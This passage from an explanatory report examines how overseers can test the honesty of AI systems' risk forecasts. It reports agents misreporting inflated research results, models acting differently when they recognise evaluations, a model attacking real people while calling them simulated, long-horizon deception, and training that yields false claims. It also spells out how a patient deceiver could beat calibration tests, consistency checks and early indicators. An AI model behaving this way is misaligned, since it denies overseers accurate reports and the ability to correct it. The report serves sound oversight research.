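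Rewarding calibration directly can make a forecaster less honest. Suppose outages have followed 30% of the agent's forecasts of 20%. The agent can bring that rate closer to 20% by also forecasting 20% for a few actions it knows are safe. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) shows that, in one setting, an honest forecaster's measured error grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of forecasts, while a strategic forecaster can keep it to a power of the logarithm of that number, which grows much more slowly.

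Another measure, U-calibration, rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty, according to *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), which is a problem for an overseer already worried about vague forecasts. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) notes that no previously known calibration measure made honesty exactly optimal, and tries to construct one that does. Squared error makes honesty optimal but measures calibration poorly, since even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 50% for a fair coin toss scores 0.25. For now, it seems safer to reward low squared error and use calibration only as a diagnostic.

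### Passing without knowing anything

A good calibration record doesn't show that the forecaster is informed. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that someone who knows nothing about the process being forecast can pass the calibration test on every possible sequence of outcomes. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes this result and the many similar ones that followed.

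The forecaster has to randomise. An opponent who controls the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, and every fixed forecasting rule fails badly against this opponent. The forecaster can instead choose at random between two nearby numbers, such as 49% and 51%, with odds that depend on its record so far. An opponent who has to settle the weather before seeing which number comes up can no longer make both wrong by much.

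In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni extended the result to any test that looks at a fixed number of forecasts and outcomes and that a perfectly informed expert would probably pass. Olszewski and Sandroni extended it in 2008 to tests with no fixed end date. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, prove a version of it by treating the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. A forecaster who knew which process nature was using could pass by reporting the truth. The minimax theorem says that in a game like this, a player who can randomise loses nothing by having to choose first. So some randomised forecasting method passes almost as reliably whatever process nature uses. The proof doesn't show how to construct this method, and Sandroni and Shmaya caution that it could be very complex in practice.

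Ignorance limits what the forecaster can gain. A server agent that couldn't tell safe actions from dangerous ones could pass by reporting 25% every time, but the overseer would then reject everything. To get 80% of its proposals approved, the agent has to know which ones to merge. Jain and Perchet conclude more generally that a forecaster can be calibrated without information, but can gain more from manipulation with it.

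Some tests are exempt from these results, but each needs something that an ordinary track record lacks. Olszewski and Sandroni's test requires the forecaster to submit a complete theory before any data arrive, giving a probability for every event after every possible history, including histories that never happen. For each theory, the test specifies a set of outcome sequences that together have probability zero if the theory is true, but that include some close to every possible sequence. It rejects the theory if the actual sequence falls in that set, so a true theory passes with probability one. Any random method of inventing theories fails on a set of sequences that is "large" in a topological sense, though this doesn't mean that the sequences are likely. An overseer might imitate the test by freezing a copy of the forecasting system and questioning it about invented histories, but could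 cover only a few of them.

Sandroni and Shmaya use only forecasts about what actually happened, but they restrict what the world can be like. They assume that the order of outcomes carries no information, as with repeated tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. They also need an infinite amount of data, so even a record of a million forecasts would not be enough. With both conditions they can construct a test that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing, but neither condition is enough alone.

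Echenique and Shmaya (2007), in *You won't harm me if you fool me*, accept that some false theories will pass and try to make them harmless. Their test always passes a true theory, and passes a false one only if adopting it would do the decision-maker no substantial harm compared with acting on her own initial theory. She therefore needs to have an initial theory. But an overseer who began by assuming a 25% risk for everything would reject all 1,000 proposals and get 0, the same as it gets from the merged forecasts. By this standard the deceptive agent has done no harm, even though honest forecasts would have brought the overseer 375.

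A more recent idea is to test whether a forecaster can find things out. In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) analyse a contract that pays the forecaster a fixed fee, asks it to name the outcome it considers least likely, and penalises it if that outcome occurs. If there are two possible outcomes and the forecaster considers them equally likely, it expects to pay the penalty half the time without further information. In one of their examples, a pilot study lowers this to three-eighths. If the penalty is 80, the study costs 5 and the fee is 37, a forecaster able to run the study expects to gain 2 by accepting the contract, while one that can't expects to lose 3. The contract doesn't deter a charlatan who is wrongly confident, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract that deters charlatans regardless of their beliefs also deters experts.

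These tests are designed to catch ignorance, but the deceptive server agent knows the risks. Comparison with a rival is probably the most useful test against an informed deceiver. Barreras and Riascos pay each of two forecasters the amount by which it beats the other's Brier score, plus a small bonus. An informed forecaster expects to profit by telling the truth, while an ignorant one that prepares for the worst declines to take part because its rival might be informed. The method works even when there is only one outcome to score.

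A rival also gives the overseer the missing benchmark. If a second forecaster scores 0.1475 on the same actions, the overseer has reason to ask why the first scored 0.1775. The method fails if the two make identical forecasts, because each then receives the bonus whatever happens. Two copies of the same model would therefore be poor rivals.

### Results that the system reports itself

Every test so far assumes that the overseer knows what happened. But for task forecasts, the overseer often learns the result from the system that did the task. This can go wrong, as the research group Epoch AI found when it asked AI agents to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the agents' results with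 a method from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

Both agents made little progress and began repeating almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so the best of several runs makes the method look better than it is. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the mean, even if the method does nothing. In the transcripts, both agents recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures, while Sol left them out of its write-up.

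Owen and Bye credited Sol with 15% of the human method's improvement, after excluding the inflated gains and allowing for the slower training that Sol's method caused. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Both write-ups described their methods in detail as if they were new and important, although the methods did little and drew on existing work. Owen and Bye say the write-ups contained no direct untruths, and they leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent.

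Encouragingly, the researchers caught the exaggeration, but they had to check every result, with access to the transcripts and a known human result for comparison. An overseer who only entered the agents' reported scores in a track record would have recorded two successes.

### Building a reputation in order to use it

A system with a verified record of accurate forecasts may still be waiting for a better opportunity to deceive. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who has to decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. Words alone can't establish reliability, so people earn credibility by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Someone with bad motives therefore also has a reason to be accurate, until they can benefit more from exploiting the trust they have built.

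A record of accurate small forecasts can rule out careless deceivers but not patient ones. Suppose the overseer starts with a 10% suspicion that the system is deceptive, split evenly between a careless kind, which would be caught lying in one of every 100 small forecasts, and a patient kind, which never lies about small matters. After 500 accurate forecasts, the careless kind is almost ruled out, since it would have had less than a 1% chance of producing such a record, and the overall suspicion has fallen to about 5%. It will stay there however many accurate small forecasts follow, because an honest system and a patient deceiver would both make them.

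A patient deceptive system should lie when it would gain more from the lie than it could still gain by staying credible. Small forecasts that are checked quickly are the easiest way to build credibility, because the system gives up little by being accurate on them. Microsoft advises watching an agent for two to four weeks before letting it act alone, so such a system would have only a short, predictable time to wait.

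A long record of honest forecasts can also hide the first lies. Suppose the server agent has made 1,000 honest forecasts of 5%, and 50 outages have followed. It then reports 5% for 50 actions whose true risk is 45%. About 22 of them cause outages, but the overall frequency rises only to 6.9%, less than 2 percentage points above the stated 5%. An overseer who looked at the latest 50 forecasts separately would see the problem at once.

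Jain and Perchet find a related weakness in decision-makers who learn from experience by responding to each signal with the action that has worked best after it in the past. In their example, the forecaster uses one signal for low risk and another for high risk during the first half of the game, then swaps them. Because the decision-maker still relies on the earlier results, it chooses the wrong actions for much of the second half. The forecaster scores an average of about 2.55 per round, compared with at most 2 if it had to stay calibrated.

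An overseer might naturally start with small decisions and raise the stakes gradually. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, find that this can be the best arrangement when the possible conflict of interest is large. In their model, the party with the hidden bias receives advice and then acts on it, which resembles an AI agent acting on information from its user more than one giving forecasts. A biased party behaves well in the early rounds because later ones are more valuable, though it sometimes reveals its bias while little is at stake. In the final round it does what it wants, because no later rounds remain. Raising the stakes gradually therefore filters out some biased parties, but the rest act on their bias when the stakes are highest.

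Accuracy on immediate forecasts is therefore weak evidence of honesty about the long run, and treating it as strong evidence would help a deceiver. With the second set of weights in the leverage table, the task forecast was the best target, with a leverage of 0.25 against 0.16 for the long-run forecast. If a month of accurate reports persuades the overseer to raise the weight on the agent's long-run forecasts from 0.2 to 0.3, leaving the task weight unchanged, the leverage of the long-run forecast rises to 0.3² × 4 = 0.36 and it becomes the best target again.

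## Forecasts that come due too late to correct the decision

An overseer who approves the server agent's migration today won't learn for at least two years whether the firm can still audit the agent. By then the old software will be gone and the firm may have replaced the agent, so a penalty for a false forecast would come too late to deter anyone. Calibration tests and scoring rules work on short-term forecasts because outcomes arrive regularly, but here the overseer has no outcomes yet to check.

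Some long-run forecasts are about the world, such as whether the vendor will keep supporting the new log format. Others are about the system itself, such as whether the agent will follow its instructions once nobody reviews its commands. Overseers usually base the first kind on expert judgment and past cases and the second on the system's behaviour in tests, so a deceptive system would distort them in different ways.

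### Accuracy at 5, 10 and 25 years

Few people have measured how accurate long-range forecasts are. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that old forecasts are often too imprecise to assess, and that even a precise one may depend on figures that nobody reliably collects any more. The server forecast has both problems, since "more secure" is vague and the agent wants to replace the logs.

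*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the few direct measurements. It scores forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 and that came fully due only in 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible changes to national borders. The researchers chose slow-moving topics to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. The errors below are Brier scores, so always answering 50% would score 0.25.

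| Topic | Experts' average error | Non-experts' average error | Rise in error per extra year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

At these rates, a non-expert's error doubles for nuclear weapons, from about 0.04 to 0.08, when the forecast looks 25 years ahead instead of 5, and nearly triples for borders, from about 0.06 to 0.16. Experts did better on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

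Part of the rise has nothing to do with skill, because more countries change over 25 years than over 5, and it is easier to score well on very rare events. A forecaster who knew what fraction of the candidates would go nuclear, but not which ones, and gave each candidate that probability would have scored about 0.02 at 5 years and 0.10 at 25. Horizon and expertise together explained only about 5% of the variation in error, so horizon alone is a poor guide to how wrong a particular forecast will be. The samples were also small, with only four of the 1988 forecasters counted as experts, and the answer scale was so coarse that 65% of the answers were zero.

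AI changes much faster than national borders, and a forecast about it can go badly wrong within three years. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

AI systems have no long record of forecasting. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of language models on questions about future events, began in 2024, so it can't yet show how accurate the models' ten-year forecasts are.

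### Honest error as cover

A deceptive forecast is harder to spot when honest forecasts are often far off. Let σ be the typical gap between an honest forecast and the best estimate that the evidence would support. Suppose the overseer penalises a shift of d by how unusual it would be as an honest error, so that the penalty grows with (d/σ)². Then δ, the forecast's distortability in the leverage formula, is proportional to σ². If σ is 5 percentage points for task forecasts and 20 for two-year forecasts, the two-year forecast is 16 times as easy to distort, even before the overseer allows for the delay. To make the two forecasts' leverage equal, the overseer would have to give the two-year forecast a quarter of the weight.

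Waiting for a track record to build up takes too long. Suppose the agent always reports an 8% risk of disaster, just under the 9% limit for approval, when an honest estimate would be 20%. The overseer would need about 21 outcomes before the gap between the reported risk and the observed rate typically exceeded two standard errors. With four such decisions a year and a two-year wait for each outcome, collecting them would take about seven years.

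More discussion may not narrow the range. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters debated short- and long-run threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about long-run threats from AI, and neither group changed the other's views much. If informed people who are trying to be accurate can still disagree after four months of debate, a system can pick whichever end of the range suits it and point to credible forecasters who agree.

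### Checking forecasts against each other

Some checks need no outcomes, because related forecasts constrain each other. A risk can't be smaller over two years than over the first month. If a risk f recurs independently in each of T periods, the chance that it strikes at least once is

1 − (1 − f)^T

so a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, an example Tetlock and colleagues use, becomes a 63.4% chance over a century.

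Suppose the server agent puts the risk of a serious gap in the logs at 2% for the first month and 5% for the first two years. If the monthly risk stayed the same, the two-year figure would be about 38%. The overseer should ask why the agent's figure is so much lower, though the answer may be innocent. People routinely underestimate how fast risk adds up, and some simply average the yearly figures, as Tetlock and colleagues point out. The agent could reply that the risk is highest in the first month, while the software is new. The 38% figure assumes a constant risk, and an overseer who can't defend that assumption can insist only that the two-year figure be at least 2%.

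Conditional forecasts give the overseer more numbers to check against each other. Suppose the agent honestly believes there is a 30% chance that the vendor will drop the log format within three months. It expects audits to fail with probability 50% if that happens and 10% if it doesn't. The overall probability of audit failure is then 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%. If the agent reports those three forecasts honestly but gives 8% as the total, the overseer can detect the inconsistency by doing the same calculation.

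But the agent can pass the consistency check by reporting an 8% risk whether or not the vendor drops the format. Its forecast about the vendor, which comes due in three months, is honest. It lies only in the conditional forecasts, which nobody can check for two years. A consistency check thus encourages a deceiver to be accurate about whatever comes due early and to make its other forecasts consistent.

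An overseer can make false forecasts harder to keep consistent by putting related questions to separate copies of the system that can't see each other's answers or tell which decision depends on them. A careless liar would then contradict itself. Copies with the same aims might still give consistent false answers, particularly if the simplest false answer is also the most obvious.

### Forecasts that drift

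An honest forecaster who expects to raise a 5% forecast to 20% next month should raise it now. Today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts that might replace it, so honest revisions shouldn't be predictably upward or downward.

Suppose the honest two-year risk of losing the audit trail is 20%, and a review is due after six months. The review has a 25% chance of finding a fault, which would raise the risk to 50%, and a 75% chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to 10%, so the average stays at 20%. If the agent reports 5% to win approval and then turns honest at the review, its forecast rises to 50% or 10%, an average increase of 15 points. These revisions have a standard deviation of about 17 points, so over nine migrations that average increase would be about 2.6 standard errors above zero. The overseer would have good evidence of a slant well before any of the two-year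 forecasts came due.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, show that the size of the revisions also matters. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They prove that a rational forecaster's movement must, on average, equal the fall in uncertainty. The example works out as follows:

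1. The honest forecast starts with an uncertainty of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.
2. After the review, uncertainty is 0.25 if there is a fault and 0.09 if there isn't, for an average of 0.13. It has fallen by 0.03.
3. The squared changes are 0.3² = 0.09 and 0.1² = 0.01, which also average 0.03.

The deceptive forecast moves by 0.0525 on average, while its uncertainty rises from 0.0475 to 0.13. The test can also detect when a forecaster adds noise to hide a bias. A forecast that goes from 20% to 30% and back, twice, has no overall drift, but it has moved by 0.04 without becoming more certain.

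A deceptive agent can pass both tests by repeating its original forecast. If it reports a 5% risk at the start and 5% again at the review, its forecast has no drift, no movement and no fall in uncertainty. The remedy is to have someone else make the later forecast. If an independent team reviews nine migrations after six months and puts the average risk at 20%, it exposes the agent's 5% as too low. This works only if the team can find the fault without relying on the agent, since an agent that supplies all the logs for the review could also omit the fault from them.

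Honest forecasts can also fail the drift test when one surprise affects them all. Forecasters who underestimated AI progress would have had to revise many forecasts in the same direction, one after another. An overseer should count those revisions as closer to one mistake than to dozens.

### Early indicators

Another way to avoid waiting is to measure something early that predicts the late result. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) show how to combine several short-term measures for this purpose. They use past cases to learn which long-run outcome tends to follow each combination of early results, then predict the outcome of a new case. They tested the method on a California job training experiment. Employment rates from the first year and a half would have given a good estimate of the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with a standard error 35%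 smaller than that of the estimate made by waiting the full nine years.

The method depends on two assumptions. The action must affect the long-run outcome only through the early measures, and those measures must predict the outcome as well in the new case as in the old ones.

The first assumption failed in a well-known medical case. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors gave survivors drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported its main results in 1991, tested these drugs only in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had been shown to suppress. Of roughly 750 patients in each group, 63 died on the drugs and 26 on a placebo. The drugs reduced the irregular heartbeats but harmed patients in another way.

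In the server example, suppose the overseer has records of 200 earlier migrations at other firms. Of the firms whose new logs captured at least 95% of commands in the first month, 10% later failed an audit, compared with 30% of the others. The agent's software captures 97%, so the overseer predicts a 10% risk of a failed audit. If the missing 3% are the commands that the agent plans to use for work it wants to hide, this prediction is worthless, even though nobody has falsified the measurement or the past records. The 10% rate comes from firms whose logs missed commands at random.

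Once the agent knows that approval depends on the share of commands captured, it can also raise that share directly by running thousands of trivial commands that the software records perfectly. In the leverage model, relying on an indicator like this increases k, the effect of an early fact on the long-run forecast, so a false one-month measurement can do as much harm as a false two-year promise.

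This still helps in one respect, because an overseer can inspect a one-month measurement. Indicators work best when the system can't write to them and doesn't know which ones count. Athey and colleagues also suggest testing the method on outcomes that arrive sooner, for example by checking whether one-month logs predict a six-month audit. That test would catch an ordinary bad indicator, but it would miss an agent that waited until month seven to use the gap.

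### Scoring forecasters against one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward accuracy on questions that may never have an answer. It divides skilled forecasters into groups and scores each person by how close they come to the median forecast of another group. If a forecaster expects the other group to be honest and well informed, their best guess at its median is their own honest estimate. On questions that did have answers, the method worked about as well as scoring against the truth.

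The reasoning fails if the forecasters expect each other to lie. Suppose the honest estimate of the risk is 20%, but each forecaster expects the others to report 5%. Each then gets a perfect score by reporting 5%. Human forecasters who don't know each other would have trouble coordinating on the same false number. Copies of one model might not need to coordinate, since each could work out what the others would report.

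Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from revealing what only they know. Suppose the server agent knows about the gap in the logs and puts the risk at 60%, while the other forecasters haven't heard of the gap and will report 15%. An agent that honestly reported 60% would receive a squared-error penalty of 0.45² ≈ 0.20, which it could avoid by keeping quiet about the gap and reporting 15%. This is a serious drawback in oversight, where the acting system often knows the most, so the method suits outside forecasters with similar information much better than it suits the agent.

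Even when outside forecasters serve as the benchmark, someone has to choose which ones. In Karger and colleagues' tournament, the specialists were more alarmed about AI than the superforecasters were, so an agent would have had a reason to sound like whichever group it was scored against.

### Forecasting the system's own conduct

Before giving a system more freedom, an overseer has to predict how it will use that freedom. The main evidence is usually its behaviour in tests. The August *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that the company's systems are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful aims that its staff haven't noticed. The argument is based on experience with earlier models, knowledge of the company's training processes and the results of its alignment tests. The report lists as one limitation that the models may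 recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Such forecasts can change quickly. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. It kept the rating at "low" for the next version, Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with that rating but complained that such assessments consist of gathering a lot of data and then going by feel.

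A system can distort this forecast without saying anything false, by behaving well when it thinks someone is testing it. This is deception if the system chose the good behaviour to mislead the overseer about how it will behave later, as the weak signaller did when it defended in order to look strong.

Suppose the server agent completes 1,000 test tasks without misbehaving. If it misbehaved in more than about 0.3% of such tasks, the overseer would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing it happen. Now suppose the agent recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 100 tasks show how it behaves when it believes nobody is testing it, and from those the overseer can rule out only misbehaviour rates above about 3%. That limit is ten times weaker, even though the test results look the same.

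### How often systems recognise tests

Systems now very often consider whether they are being evaluated. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). In the same body of work, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

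Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2, 43%, measures something different. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored them from 1 to 10. The figure is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, meaning that the internal readings connected an awareness of being tested to a particular choice the model made. It was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

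The 96% overstates recognition, because a model can consider whether it is in a test and conclude that it isn't. The 43% is closer to what an overseer needs to know, though it depends on how the judge read the internal evidence and doesn't show which way the choices went. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour, and an overseer can't adjust the forecast without one.

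The trend extends beyond one company. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

### What recognition does to behaviour

A system may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured recognition and behaviour separately in models given harmful requests with and without clues that they were in an evaluation. In one condition, the models could see records of recent evaluations and were prompted to consider their situation. DeepSeek-R1 then mentioned being evaluated in 92% of cases, up from 6%, but its share of safe answers rose only from 1% to 7%. DeepSeek-V3 mentioned it less often, in 55% of cases, up from 3%, yet its share of safe answers rose from 55% to 93%. The records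 may also have shown the models earlier refusals to copy, so recognition might not explain all of V3's improvement. These models are now old, but the distinction between recognition and behaviour still applies.

A change in behaviour need not be strategic either. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model might learn from human writing about students who guess what the examiner wants, and copy the pattern without aiming to mislead anyone. This resembles sycophancy. The forecast is still wrong, but the system may have no plan for what to do after approval.

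Recent evidence on the size and direction of the effect is mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this awareness had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and found that all six did worse in the tests. An overseer who relied on the test results would have been too pessimistic, which is the opposite of what a deceiver would want.

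Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling an agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large difference, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The models with the largest gaps were also the ones that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A system's belief about what the overseer wants to measure seems to matter more than its belief that it is being measured.

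The LessWrong writer peralice (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Claude Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts in 34% of runs on a task that tempted models to do so. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment measured agent behaviour, this fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which took shortcuts in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The line revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence, so the newer model may have taken it as a hint about what to do. Either way, an overseer who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the rate without the line by a factor of about five. The work took a couple of days, and peralice describes it as very tentative and reports only the wording change that seemed most likely to have an effect.

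A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because a system that wants approval has a reason to fake good behaviour but not bad.

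Newer models did better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. In tests that a model can't tell from real use, it should behave equally well if training is responsible and worse if awareness is.

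Such tests are possible, at least for some models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a setup whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. But such setups have to improve as models do. It is also difficult to compare runs where a model suspects a test with runs where it doesn't when only 4% of the runs are free of suspicion. In separate work, AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were in a test.

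Tests can mislead even when a system doesn't recognise them, because they are usually short. In *LH-DECEPTION*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 11 models work through 14 linked consulting tasks for a simulated supervisor, with setbacks such as lost research data. A separate auditor then read the whole record. Some models that seemed honest in short tests deceived the supervisor substantially over the longer job, often by adding further deceptions to an earlier one. The supervisor and the auditor were themselves language models, so the rates may not carry over to human workplaces. But a company that watches an agent for two weeks before letting it act alone could easily miss behaviour that develops over two months.

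OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use, which gives overseers a result to compare this forecast with. But the comparison only covers decisions that come up often enough in ordinary work to be counted. It can't show an overseer what the server agent would do on the one occasion when it could erase its own audit trail unnoticed, because there are no earlier occasions to look at.

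## Training on a rater's forecast of the outcome

Ordinary training can teach a system to distort forecasts even if the system doesn't start with any aim of misleading anyone. In foresight feedback, a rater scores an answer before the outcome is known, so the rating depends on a prediction that the answer can influence. Training on these ratings reinforces answers that lead to better outcomes, but it also reinforces answers that only make the rater more optimistic, which are often easier to produce. In the leverage model, the rater's forecast has a great deal of weight, and the system is rewarded before the forecast can be checked, so the reward doesn't penalise a false forecast.

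Liang and colleagues compare this with hindsight feedback, which raters give after seeing the outcome, real or simulated.

### Where the rater's belief enters

Their definitions describe a person who consults an AI assistant until time k and then acts on the advice. The person's utility is the total value of what follows over the next N steps:

U = Σ γ^t × r(s_t, a_t), summed from t = k to t = k + N

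Here s_t is the state of the world at time t, a_t is what the person does, and r is how much the person values the result. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that gives later results less weight.

Let z be the person's state of mind when the conversation ends, and let EU(s, z) be the utility the person would get on average if the world were really in state s. The two values are then

Foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

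Hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s)

In the first line, b is the person's own belief about the world. In the second, P is the corresponding estimate from a world model, a separate model that simulates what happens next. The assistant's words change z, which appears twice in the foresight value. z belongs in EU because advice affects what the person does, but it also appears in b, so the same words affect how well the person expects things to turn out. The hindsight value still includes the effect on what the person does, but removes the effect on what they expect.

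For example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. The only affordable one has no resolution listed and a 30% chance of being 8K. A suitable television is worth +1, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the assistant reports the uncertainty honestly, the shopper buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If the assistant claims that the television is 8K and the shopper becomes 95% sure of it, the shopper buys it. The foresight value is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so foresight feedback rewards the false claim. The hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so hindsight feedback penalises it.

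### The experiment with simulated customers

Liang and colleagues trained small language models to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each scenario the customer had one essential requirement and chose among three options, each with a price and eight other features. The customer had to ask the assistant about the features. The assistant could read the full list, though some entries were marked as unspecified.

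The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged which of two conversations was more satisfactory. Each task used 10,000 of these comparisons for training. With foresight feedback, the simulated customer compared the conversations straight after deciding what to buy. With hindsight feedback, it first learned whether its purchase met the requirement.

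The researchers measured true utility separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Paying $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

They also compared two training methods. DPO adjusts the model directly to fit a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO lets the model try new answers and scores them with a reward model. These are the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

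| Method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Foresight | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Foresight | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the assistants trained on foresight feedback were almost perfectly satisfied, but they would have done better to buy nothing. PPO made this worse, perhaps because a model that can try new answers finds more that raters overrate. In one conversation where none of the televisions had 8K resolution, the foresight-trained assistant said that two did, while the hindsight-trained one said that none did. The restaurant and course tasks produced the same pattern.

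Foresight training on shopping alone also lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy at recognising made-up answers to general questions, from 57% to 50%. After hindsight training, its accuracy was 58%.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, tested whether foresight training had confused the models about the products or only changed what they claimed. The researchers controlled what Llama-3-8B knew about the feature a customer wanted. When the feature list showed that it was missing, the model claimed it was present 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the list didn't specify the feature, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These beliefs had changed less than its claims, so the model had mostly stopped reporting what it knew.

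This meets the part of the definition of deception that requires the system not to believe its claim, but it doesn't establish intent. The larger increase for unspecified features is also a bad sign for long-run forecasts, because the system will often lack firm knowledge about the long run that would contradict an optimistic answer.

### Two hundred human shoppers

The results so far depend on a language model playing the customer. As a check, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same shop as the simulated customer in all ten.

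They then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO on either foresight or hindsight feedback. Participants could ask about the required feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, and buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

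| Measure | Foresight training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants. For the foresight-trained assistant, the first rating also didn't correlate significantly with true utility, so it didn't help identify which customers had received bad advice.

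The study used real human judgment, but its stakes and timing were unrealistic because the products were imaginary and participants typically finished in about five minutes. In the server example, this is like approving the migration and immediately learning whether the backups work. The study supports hindsight feedback for task forecasts whose outcomes are known quickly, but it doesn't test forecasts over two years.

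### Why simulated outcomes can help

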